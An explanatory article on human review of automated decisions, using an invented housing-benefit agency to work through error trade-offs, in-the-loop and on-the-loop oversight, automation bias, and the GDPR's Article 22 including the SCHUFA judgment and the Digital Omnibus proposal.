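# Human review of automated decisions: what the law requires, how to carry it out, and what it can correct

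## Automated decisions and the points where people enter them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Governments and companies use such software to decide benefit claims, credit applications and job applications. The software need not be artificial intelligence. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, includes programs that follow fixed rules. That seems right, because old benefits software that applies an income limit can reject a claim that nobody has read, just as a machine-learning model can.

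Lawmakers in many countries have tried to limit the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to take part in them or review them afterwards. That involvement is meaningful when the person has the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome. A clerk who must approve every refusal by noon and cannot open the file has little meaningful involvement.

Decision support is software output, such as a score or recommendation, that a person should weigh before deciding. In 2017, Durham Constabulary, a police force in northern England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided who went into custody and who into rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a Dutch consultation paper, treats a decision as "based solely" on automated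 processing when no meaningful human intervention takes place. On that reading, decision support becomes automated decision-making when an officer passes on every score without reading it. The EDPS, by contrast, does not class recommendation tools as automated decision-making, but it advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on one to treat it as if it ran on its own.

### One claim, from data to court

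An invented agency pays a housing benefit. It makes 10,000 decisions a month and has four reviewers. Its software gets 800 of those decisions wrong before anyone checks them. All figures for the agency are illustrative.

A warehouse worker with irregular shifts applies for a benefit. The software collects the income she declared on the form, her employer's payroll record and her earlier claims, then runs this data through a rule or a model. A rule might read "refuse if monthly income exceeds the limit". A model is a formula that engineers have fitted to past cases. Here it produces a score from 0 to 100 that estimates how likely it is that the claimant has no right to the benefit. The agency has set a threshold of 70, so the software refuses the claim if the score is higher and pays it if the score is lower.

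The worker's employer has just paid her several months of missing wages in one sum, and the payroll record lists that sum as her ordinary monthly income, which conflicts with what she declared. Her score is 74 and she is refused. She objects, and an official at the agency reviews her case. If the official also refuses, she can go to court.

### Wrong refusals and wrong payments

Her case is a false positive. The software looks for claims that the agency should refuse, so a "positive" is a finding against the claimant, and a false positive is a refusal of someone who has a right to the money. A false negative is the opposite error, a payment to someone who has no right to it. (The labels swap if the software looks for people who qualify, so it pays to ask what a given system treats as a positive.) Suppose the agency's month looks like this:

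| | Software refuses | Software pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant has no right to the benefit | 1,500 | 300 (false negatives) | 1,800 |
| Claimant has a right to the benefit | 500 (false positives) | 7,700 | 8,200 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

The agency could truthfully advertise 92% accuracy for the month, even though 500 of its 2,000 refusals are wrong. The error rate among refusals, one in four, is more useful for judging a review of those refusals.

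Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the agency raised it to 80, wrong refusals might fall to 300 while wrong payments rose to 600. Total errors would rise from 800 to 900, but the warehouse worker would get her benefit. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to leave a family without rent money than to pay someone who does not qualify. Someone has to make that judgment, because it cannot be derived from data.

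### Four points where a person can act

At the design stage, staff and suppliers choose the data, what the model should predict and the threshold. These choices affect every case, but the people making them don't look at individual claims, so they will not notice, for example, a payroll record that contains three months' wages.

The first reviewer checks the software's output before the decision takes effect and can override it, meaning depart from what the software recommended or decided. The EDPS considers oversight at this stage potentially the most consequential, because the harm has not happened yet. But time limits what the reviewer can check. If each of the four reviewers has 150 working hours a month, checking every case leaves 3.6 minutes for each. Checking only the refusals leaves 18 minutes, which is enough to open a payslip, but then 8,000 payments go out with no human involvement,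 including the 300 that are wrong. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, an article by Binns and Veale, examines this sort of multi-stage process, in which an organisation may automate decisions for some people while a human handles the rest. An agency that describes such a process as "human-reviewed" may be describing only the cases that a human handles.

A second decision is a new decision on the same case, which an official makes after the affected person objects. Only people who object get one, and hardly anyone objects to a payment. People also need to know that there is something to contest. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports of US state governments that failed to tell people about a decision, explained it inadequately or left out how to appeal. It also describes "recourse", a narrower idea from computer science, which means showing people what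 they could change about themselves to get a different result. Recourse assumes that the decision was correct. Telling the warehouse worker to earn less would not help her, because her income was low enough all along. She needs somebody to correct the record.

The last point is judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful but does not make the decision again itself. If a judge found that the agency had ignored evidence it had to consider, for example, the agency would have to look at the claim again. Few claimants get that far. Lyons and colleagues point out that cost, time and ignorance of their rights can keep people out of court, which they find especially worrying where automated decisions fall mostly on vulnerable groups.

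### In the loop and on the loop

Laws and product brochures often use two phrases to describe how the first review is arranged. "Human in the loop" means that a person must act before a decision takes effect. For example, a refusal letter stays in a queue until a reviewer approves it. "Human on the loop" means that a person watches an automated process and can step in, such as when letters go out at midnight unless a reviewer stops one.

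People use the terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to define them by cause and effect. A human in the loop is a "gate", without whom the process yields no decision. A human on the loop is a "switch", who can redirect a process that otherwise runs to its end. The simplest test is to imagine that all the reviewers are absent. If no decisions go out, the reviewers were in the loop, and if all the decisions still go out, they were at most on it. An older scale of automation places "the computer acts if the human approves" one step below "the human has limited time to veto", which treats the difference as one of degree. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between those two steps, and the test supports them, because without the person the process stops at the first step but continues at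 the second.

They divide the on-the-loop role further by timing:

- Synchronous: the person can intervene before the particular decision takes effect. Delay as such does not matter. If the agency holds its letters until a Friday check, the check is still synchronous.
- Asynchronous: the person reads the logs afterwards and adjusts the system. This helps next month's claimants and does nothing for the worker who already has her refusal.
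- Anticipatory: the person sets limits in advance, for example that the software may never refuse a claim when two income records conflict. Baum and Laux count this as involvement only if the person can inspect the results and revise the limits while the system is in use. Otherwise it is just design.

One person can hold several of these roles. In their example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm each lane change (in the loop), can overrule the route (on the loop) and can only adjust the emergency braking settings beforehand, because the braking happens too fast for anyone to stop it. A person's role also depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. The official who makes a second decision in the worker's case is a gate for that new decision, even though the original refusal took effect without her.

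Someone who must approve every case and clicks "approve" without thinking is in the loop by definition, but may do no good. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term "overseer" for a person whom the organisation has systematically prepared and who can monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They argue that an overseer on the loop may protect people better than someone in the loop who approves cases perfunctorily. That is plausible, but they also concede that watching a process that runs on its own demands steady vigilance and offers little to keep the overseer engaged. Where the same employee has to approve cases and oversee the system, they recommend an independent overseer higher up who looks at the overall pattern.

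They also ask how the person's thinking depends on the machine. In a complementary arrangement, the reviewer could in principle reach the same judgment without the machine, as can a judge who reads a risk score alongside the rest of the case. In a hybrid arrangement, the judgment could not have the same content without it. Their example is a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display. In a benefits agency, the difference may depend on what the reviewer's screen shows. A reviewer who can see the payslips has independent grounds for disagreeing with the software, but one who sees only a score and the software's own summary of the file does not.

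*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) sorts the arrangements differently, from trivial monitoring, through a single human action at the end, to close interaction between person and machine. It warns that failures are often outside the person's control, so blaming the reviewer becomes scapegoating. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price conclude that policymakers should regulate the human and machine as one system instead of carelessly adding a human.

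### Automation bias, tainted data and faulty design

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, even against other evidence. A reviewer shows this bias when they have the worker's payslips, which show the back pay, but approve the refusal anyway because the score is 74. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, describes it as "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output (European Commission, *Article 14*). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that it is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that researchers had documented it well in aviation long before the Act. Later experiments found it in other occupations, including among radiologists reading mammograms.

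Tainted data are input or training data that are false, out of date, unlawfully obtained or shaped by past discrimination. The worker's payroll record is false input. Tainted training data can harm more people. If the agency's investigators spent years checking claims mainly from one immigrant district, they will have found most of their fraud there, and a model trained on their files will give everyone from that district a higher score, including people whose own records are perfect.

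A faulty design is a wrong rule, target or threshold built into the system, which produces wrong decisions even from correct data. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school exam grades on the basis of each school's past results. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students were disproportionately affected. Correcting the data could not fix this, because even with accurate past results the method would have marked down a brilliant student at a school with a poor record. A reviewer who overrides the algorithm can correct one student's grade, but the rule will keep producing the same error for others.

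### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The legal requirement for a human decision-maker is older than most of the technology. France's parliament adopted the country's data protection law on 21 December 1977, and the law is dated 6 January 1978. Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), bars courts from basing any decision that involves an assessment of human behaviour on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions of that sort may use such processing, but not as their sole basis. Article 3 gives everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results are used against them. Article 36 lets people demand the correction or deletion of data that are inaccurate, outdated or unlawfully collected, and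 in most disputes the organisation bears the burden of proof.

Few countries followed until the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. Its Article 15 required member states to grant people the right not to be subject to a decision that has legal effects on them or significantly affects them, and that is "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" such as creditworthiness or conduct. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces the provision to the French law and quotes two concerns that the European Commission expressed during the drafting. One, raised about its 1990 proposal, was that people would lose influence over decisions if institutions judged them by their "data shadow" alone. The other was what is called automation bias, though the Commission didn't use the term: a human decision-maker may give too much weight to the "apparently objective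 and incontrovertible character" of a machine's result.

The word "solely" was hard to interpret from the start. Read strictly, it covers no decisions, since people write every program. Bygrave proposed that it should cover a decision formally attributed to a person if nobody actively assessed the machine's result before it became final. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which replaced the directive, kept the word in Article 22 and expressly added a right to obtain human intervention for some of the automated decisions it permits.

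## What human review is meant to achieve

Article 22 of the GDPR lets people demand human intervention in some automated decisions, but it does not define the purpose of that intervention. Crootof and colleagues observe that even policymakers who deliberately add a person to an automated process rarely state what they want that person to do, so nobody can judge whether adding the person worked. An agency should therefore decide what a review is for before setting it up. There are at least five plausible aims, and a review can serve one well while failing the others.

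### Five aims

The most familiar aim of human review is to correct errors. To do this, the reviewer needs evidence beyond the software's output, such as an applicant's payslips, along with time to read it and authority to override the software's decision. The review fails if wrong refusals still go out, or if the reviewer overturns as many correct decisions as wrong ones.

Michigan's unemployment agency shows how much human review may have to correct. In 2013 it introduced a system called MiDAS, which flagged claimants for fraud and sent them automated questionnaires, often to mailboxes that nobody monitored. If they didn't answer, the agency began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found 93% of these accusations wrong. The law professor Aziz Huq, in his Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should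 you do*, puts the figure at roughly 85% of 40,195 accusations. Where people worked with the system, about 44% of the accusations were still wrong. Human involvement therefore appears to have halved the error rate, but the comparison is rough, since the cases that reached a person may have differed from the rest.

A decision can also be wrong when all its data are correct, because the rule ignores something that matters. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment by assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion, when this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one. Similarly, a benefits reviewer might meet a claimant whose income exceeded the limit for one month because she sold her car to pay for a funeral. A review that only rechecks the fields the software used would miss this. The reviewer has to be able to ask about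 things the form has no box for, and the law has to leave some discretion. If the statute says to refuse everyone above the limit, the reviewer must refuse her claim even after learning about the funeral.

To give the person a hearing, a reviewer must listen to what she has to say before deciding, and then answer it. A reply that repeats the original refusal letter doesn't do this, even if the refusal was right. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada that would make such a hearing harder to provide. Software would analyse the transcript and evidence from an unemployment benefits hearing and draft a recommendation, which a human referee would sign or revise. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Most hearing transcripts take longer than five minutes to read, so the referee would mostly be judging the software's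 account of what the claimant said. Revising the draft would also trigger an investigation into the discrepancy, which would give a busy referee another reason to sign.

Another aim is to make an identifiable person answerable for the decision, so that they cannot blame the computer. This is fair only if the person was meaningfully involved. The arrangement fails as badly when the agency blames someone who could not have prevented a mistake as when nobody answers for it.

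Finally, an agency may want people to find its decisions acceptable, which requires a reviewer who can give reasons that the claimant can follow and that actually explain the outcome. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although how the organisation had gathered its data mattered far more. Acceptance is the easiest of the five aims to fake. A friendly reviewer who approves every refusal might make claimants more content without correcting any errors, so an agency that measures only satisfaction will learn little about whether its review corrects mistakes.

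### The case for human judgment

Many arguments for human involvement rest on what Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls individual justice, the idea that each case needs to be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. On this view, human reviewers would still be needed even if better software made them unnecessary for correcting errors.

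The warehouse worker's score of 74 summarises how claims with similar records turned out in the past. More data would make the comparison group smaller and more like her, but the score would still describe a group. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) similarly argues that the predictive algorithms judges use draw their authority from patterns in a population, whereas the law has traditionally drawn its authority from careful evaluation of the individual. Officials generalise too. A reviewer who thinks "people with payslips like these are usually hiding something" has not given anyone individual justice, so the argument supports human review only when the reviewer examines the case.

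Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue from procedure, which does not require a theory of what human minds can do that machines cannot. US proposals for regulating AI had concentrated on system-wide measures, such as audits and impact assessments. They argue that people should also have an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. To see how this might work at scale, they studied existing systems for handling large numbers of disputes, including the US rules for challenging credit card charges. With such a right, the warehouse worker would learn that the payroll record was the problem, send in her payslips and get an answer.

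Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, thinks people want a human in the process so that they can argue with the decision and hear reasons from someone who can justify it to them. Chatbots have since become fluent at discussing decisions, which weakens his argument unless people want an answer from someone who can change the outcome and whom they can hold to that answer.

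### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, rejects the usual grounds for such a right. He considers decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare claims and bail, and agrees that machines are not yet fit for decisions with a moral component. On accuracy, he argues that software often makes fewer mistakes than officials at tasks both can do, and that US courts have generally required an acceptable overall error rate, not a correct result for each person. On dignity, he argues that a machine could spare a claimant from facing a hurried official who airs her failings and may simply dislike her. On treating people as individuals, he says that good human judgment also relies on generalisations, and that engineers can give a model detailed information about the person.

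The case of Catherine Taylor is awkward for Huq. The authorities denied Taylor, an Arkansas woman, federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error, and one conscientious person looked into the result and found the mistake. Huq still doubts that a general right to human review would reduce errors. Reviewers make new mistakes, and people with money and education are more likely to object, whether or not they have good grounds. A reviewer also can't easily tell someone like Catherine Taylor from what Huq calls an Elizabeth Taylor, a person whose claim the software correctly refused.

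Whether he is right depends on who objects. The invented agency wrongly refuses 500 people a month and rightly refuses 1,500. Suppose its officials reverse 80% of the wrong refusals they review and mistakenly reverse 10% of the right ones. If 200 people with a good claim and 300 without one object, the review corrects 160 refusals and creates 30 wrong payments, so total errors fall from 800 to 670. But if only 50 people with a good claim and 600 without one object, the review corrects 40 refusals and creates 60 wrong payments, so total errors rise to 820. The agency might still want to keep the review if it considers a wrong refusal more than one and a half times as bad as a wrong payment.

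Huq also questions what a reviewer could add. If the law lists the facts that count, he argues, other facts are irrelevant. If the model lacks a relevant fact, he would rather the agency improve the model than correct claims one at a time. He proposes considering a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would at least require a system that meets common industry standards and does not rely on flawed training data. In the Psyche essay, he adds that auditors or an ombudsman would enforce such a right better than individual lawsuits.

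Others have since made similar arguments. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese predicts that people may one day demand machine decisions, particularly where human officials keep them waiting for years. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the right has failed on both accuracy and dignity, but wants the law to protect human agency by additional or alternative means.

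### Replies to Huq

Critics of this position can accept that officials decide badly. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that bad human decisions do not show that machines would do better, because deciding about people involves emotional and moral considerations that the comparison between humans and machines leaves out.

Fixing the system and correcting individual decisions are also less opposed than Huq suggests. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can expose an error that affects many, and Huq agrees that individual reviews might help to diagnose a faulty system. Kaminski and Urban ask for both. The warehouse worker still needs individual review, because an audit that fixes the payroll problem next spring won't help with the rent due on Friday.

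Huq imagines a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue now, while a friend who walks past sees that it is. If the screen was in fact another colour, the owner was unlucky, but the friend's mistake would need an explanation, such as poor eyesight, because what the friend sees normally depends on the screen's current colour. The owner's statistics do not. Huq accepts that this difference can matter when the state assigns responsibility for past events, but says that most government models make predictions. His concession matters more for benefits than he seems to think, because an accusation of benefit fraud concerns something the claimant has supposedly already done. Payslips can establish what the warehouse worker earned last month, so Huq's own reasoning supports checking them, though it leaves open whether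 a person or a better program should do so.

The two sides may simply disagree about hearings. Some legal theorists hold that the state can't claim a citizen's allegiance unless it lets her take part in decisions about her. Huq admits that he can't refute this view and says only that he doesn't find it compelling. An error rate won't change the minds of people who do. His argument seriously weakens the claim that human decisions are generally more accurate, but it weakens the case for a right to contest decisions much less.

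### Sympathy against equal treatment

American sentencing shows how two of the aims can conflict. Federal judges once had to follow sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm that takes the offence and the offender's record and produces a range of prison terms. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, so judges could give more weight to circumstances that the guidelines ignored. When judges depart from the range, they almost always go below it, according to a law review article cited by Crootof and colleagues.

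Sentences also came to depend more on the judge. Huq cites research in which the disparities between judges doubled, so that a defendant assigned by chance to a harsh judge could serve six months longer. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. Huq doubts that the disparities arose because judges were fitting sentences more closely to offenders, though that is possible in principle. He grants that a disparity alone does not prove a flaw, because whether it is one depends on what punishment is for.

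The same thing could happen in the benefits agency. Two claimants exceed the income limit by the same small amount, both because they sold a car to pay for a funeral. One reviewer, who has recently lost a parent, uses discretion allowed by law to approve the first claim. A colleague refuses the second. The sympathetic reviewer has done what the agency wanted by considering a fact the rule leaves out, but the agency has treated two identical cases differently. It could restore equal treatment by writing an exception for everyone who has paid for a funeral, but that exception would be another rule, and it would not help the next claimant with unusual circumstances.

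### Nine roles and the MABA-MABA trap

Crootof and colleagues sort the reasons for including a human into nine roles. Four largely match the aims above: correcting the system, justifying its decisions, protecting dignity and taking responsibility. A person may also provide resilience by taking over when the system breaks down, add friction by slowing it on purpose, or act as an interface that helps users deal with the system. The last two roles are the "warm body", included to preserve a job, and the "stand-in", included to show that somebody has done something about automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins.

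Policymakers tend to choose a human's tasks by asking what people do better than machines. Engineers call this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". It goes back to a list that Paul Fitts drew up for air traffic control in 1951, in which machines excelled at routine tasks and humans at improvising. Such lists contain some truth, but combining a flexible human with a consistent machine does not necessarily make a system that is both. The system can be as slow as a human and as rigid as a machine, because adding the person changes the work. A reviewer who used to decide claims now watches software decide them, and gradually loses the practice that would help them to notice a mistake.

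In 2017 ten sailors died when the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel. The destroyer's new navigation system had proved error-prone, so the captain ran it in manual mode, which is roughly what a MABA-MABA list would recommend. He did not know that manual mode removed safeguards and let one helmsman transfer the steering to another without either noticing. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that both helmsmen missed it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

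### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The backup supply could not reach the reactor because a routine test two days earlier had left its valves closed, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut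 off the remaining pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage passed over the designers of the control room and the managers who had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe that set it off.

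A benefits reviewer could easily end up in the same position. If one of the agency's four reviewers has 3.6 minutes for each case and approves the warehouse worker's refusal, the file will show that reviewer's name but not who set the workload or chose the threshold. Before blaming the reviewer, an investigator should ask whether a competent person with the same screen and time would have caught the error.

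### Humanwashing

Organisations also have reasons to want a reviewer who changes nothing. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company uses environmental language to make a product look better than it is. They advise anyone who sees the phrase to ask what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is of that effect. If the human has no evident effect, they say, the phrase is probably humanwashing.

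That is a good test for a review meant to catch errors. It needs adjusting for the other aims, because a reviewer may give people a real hearing without changing many results. A fairer test is whether the organisation has evidence that its reviewers do what it says they are there to do. If it can't say what they are there to do, the charge is probably true.

Companies may be tempted to add a human reviewer who does little, partly because having a human involved may exempt them from the GDPR's rules on "solely" automated decisions. Courts and regulators have therefore had to work out how much the reviewer must do.

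## When the GDPR requires a human

The GDPR does not require a person in every automated decision. Article 22 covers only a decision that an organisation bases solely on automated processing and that has legal effects on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. The organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. It must then offer safeguards, which usually include a human who will look at the case on request. To find out what the article requires in a particular case, it helps to work through five questions in order:

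1. Is there a decision?
2. Is it based solely on automated processing?
3. Does it have legal or similarly significant effects?
4. Does a contract, a law or explicit consent permit it?
5. Which safeguards does the organisation owe the person?

If the answer to any of questions 1 to 3 is no, Article 22 does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR still does, including people's rights to see and correct their data.

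Suppose the warehouse worker, still without her housing benefit, applies online for a €2,000 loan to pay the rent. The lender buys her credit score from a separate company and refuses the loan a minute later.

### Is there a decision?

The GDPR does not define "decision". This rarely matters when one organisation does everything, but when a lender uses another company's score, the lender can say it only relied on an expert score, and the scoring company can say it only supplied a number. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this problem in December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency.

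A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to delete what she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only informs its customers, who make the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so she took the authority to court. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

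The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score leads banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, so the score by itself already affected the consumer significantly. The Court was also worried that people would lose protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain that logic, because it did not know it.

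The worry about a gap is persuasive, but calling the score a decision is less natural, since a score that nobody acts on affects no one. Oddly, the same score can also be a decision when it goes to a lender that always follows it, but not when it goes to one that weighs it against other evidence. A scoring company therefore can't tell whether Article 22 applies to it without finding out how its customers use the scores. The Court gave no figure for what counts as "strongly".

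After SCHUFA, the EDPS's distinction between recommendation tools and automated decision-making is hard to defend when people nearly always follow the tool's recommendations, at least if one organisation produces the recommendation and another acts on it. The judgment is less clearly relevant to the housing agency, which calculates its own scores. In cases like the agency's, the dispute is usually over the word "solely".

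### Is it based solely on automated processing?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, endorsed guidelines in 2018 that address this question. Under the guidelines, a decision still falls under Article 22 if a person routinely applies the software's results without any real influence on them. This is close to what Bygrave proposed for the 1995 directive. Meaningful involvement roughly means that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

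An organisation should answer this question separately for each group of decisions. If the housing agency's reviewers check only the refusals and do it properly, the refusals fall outside Article 22, but the 8,000 payments remain solely automated.

### Does it have legal or similarly significant effects?

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's legal rights or position. Examples in the EDPB's guidelines include refusing someone a housing benefit, cancelling a contract and refusing someone entry to a country.

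A loan refusal is different because nobody has a legal right to a loan, but it still counts as similarly significant. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives two examples of what the article is meant to cover: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. For other cases, the guidelines suggest considering how much the decision affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes or discriminates against them. An online advertisement usually is not significant enough, but repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone the advertiser knows is in financial trouble might be.

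Article 22's wording does not require the effect to be bad for the person. The EU's directive on data protection in policing, adopted together with the GDPR, refers to an "adverse legal effect", but Article 22 does not include the word "adverse". The housing agency therefore probably needs a legal basis for its 8,000 automated payments as well as for any automated refusals.

### Contract, law or explicit consent

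A private company will usually rely on the contract exception, which permits a decision that is "necessary" for entering into or performing a contract. On the EDPB's reading, the automation itself must be necessary, and it is not if the organisation could reach the same goal by an effective and less intrusive method. A small lender whose loan officers have time to assess applications would struggle to meet that test. The guidelines suggest automation may be necessary for an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job, because it may find it practically impossible to pick out suitable candidates without first using software to sift them.

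A public authority will usually need a law authorizing it to fully automate a decision. Germany's administrative procedure act, for example, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Under such a rule, the housing agency could automatically check applicants' income against the limit, but it could not automate the decision on whether paying for a funeral justifies an exception.

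Explicit consent is often the weakest of the three. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if the person can freely refuse it, and a claimant who needs rent money can hardly refuse a public authority. A lender is more likely to obtain valid consent if it offers a real alternative, such as a decision by a loan officer at the same price and without a long wait, though it then has to employ loan officers to make those decisions.

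The GDPR further limits the use of sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, in solely automated decisions. An organisation may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must protect the person with suitable safeguards. A housing agency whose software takes disability into account would have to meet these conditions too.

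### Which safeguards follow?

If an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, and the Court of Justice said in SCHUFA that these must include the same three rights. The organisation must also tell people that it makes automated decisions, and they have a right to an explanation.

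These rights provide human review only after a decision, and only to people who ask for it. A lender that satisfies the contract exception can lawfully refuse thousands of applicants without any employee seeing their files, as long as someone with the power to change the result deals with those who object. The GDPR gives an organisation one month to tell a person what it has done about such a request. The organisation can take two more months if the request is complex or there are many requests, so a lawful answer can come much too late for someone whose rent is due within days.

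### The loan refusal

In the simplest version of the warehouse worker's loan application, the lender's software refuses everyone who scores below a cut-off, without any employee involved. The refusal is the lender's own automated decision, and it affects the worker significantly. The lender must show that automation was necessary for the contract or that she explicitly consented, and it must give her access to a person who can reconsider the decision.

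The score is probably a decision too, because the lender follows it every time. If so, the scoring company needs its own exception. It has no contract with the applicant, but the GDPR refers only to a contract with "a data controller" (an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data). That wording may be broad enough to let the scoring company rely on her application to the lender. Otherwise it needs a law that allows the decision, or her consent.

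Now suppose the lender adds an employee at the end of the process who sees the score and a button marked "confirm". Last month 1,000 applicants had scores below the cut-off, and the employee refused 980 of them. That looks like the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA, so the scoring company is still making a decision. If the employee had no other information and no practical power to disagree, the lender's refusals are also still solely automated.

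The result would differ if the employee opened the applicant's bank statements and payslips, could lend despite a bad score and sometimes did. The lender's decision would then fall outside Article 22, and so would the score, provided that the lender did not draw strongly on it. A high number of refusals suggests that the lender relied heavily on the score but does not prove it, because people with low scores may also have low incomes. A careful loan officer who never saw the scores might have refused 980 of the same 1,000. The lender therefore needs records of what the employee looked at and why 20 people got their loans.

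If the employee is meaningfully involved but still follows the score nearly every time, Article 22 covers the scoring company but perhaps not the lender. The worker can demand human intervention from the scoring company, which can correct her score but cannot lend her €2,000. She would still have to take the corrected score back to the lender and hope it reconsiders.

### A prohibition, or a right that people must invoke?

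Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this prohibits such decisions outside the exceptions or only lets people object to them. If a lender without a valid exception automatically refuses 1,000 people and ten of them object, it has broken the law 1,000 times under a prohibition but at most ten times under a right to object, depending on how it responds.

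The article's wording supports reading it as a right to object. It appears in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, and the same lawmakers wrote an explicit ban in the policing directive, which requires member states to make such decisions "prohibited" unless a law authorises them. Luca Tosoni defended this reading in *The right to object to automated individual decisions* (2021). But the article's structure suggests a prohibition. If a company could automate any decision until somebody objected, it would seldom need the exception for explicit consent. A right to object would also fail to protect people who don't know that software has made a decision about them.

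The EDPB's guidelines treat Article 22 as a prohibition, and the Court of Justice agreed in SCHUFA. It said that the prohibition applies in principle and can be infringed even if the person affected does not invoke it. Under the current text, an organisation therefore cannot wait for complaints before checking whether it has an exception. Lawmakers could change this by amending the text, which is one reason a proposal to rewrite Article 22 drew so much attention.

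### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify several EU digital laws, including the GDPR. It would have replaced the opening of Article 22 so that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three cases the article already permits. It would also have let an organisation rely on the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by software alone.

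AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised the change in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), describing the current law as a general ban that the Commission wants to move away from. This overstates the change to the opening sentence, because "may only" still forbids everything outside the list, arguably more plainly than "the right not to be subject" does. The criticism fits the contract exception better. Every lender has to decide whether to lend, so if it no longer matters that a loan officer could have made the decision, it is hard to think of a loan refusal that the exception would not cover. People would keep their right to human intervention after a decision, but companies would have much less reason to involve a person in making it.

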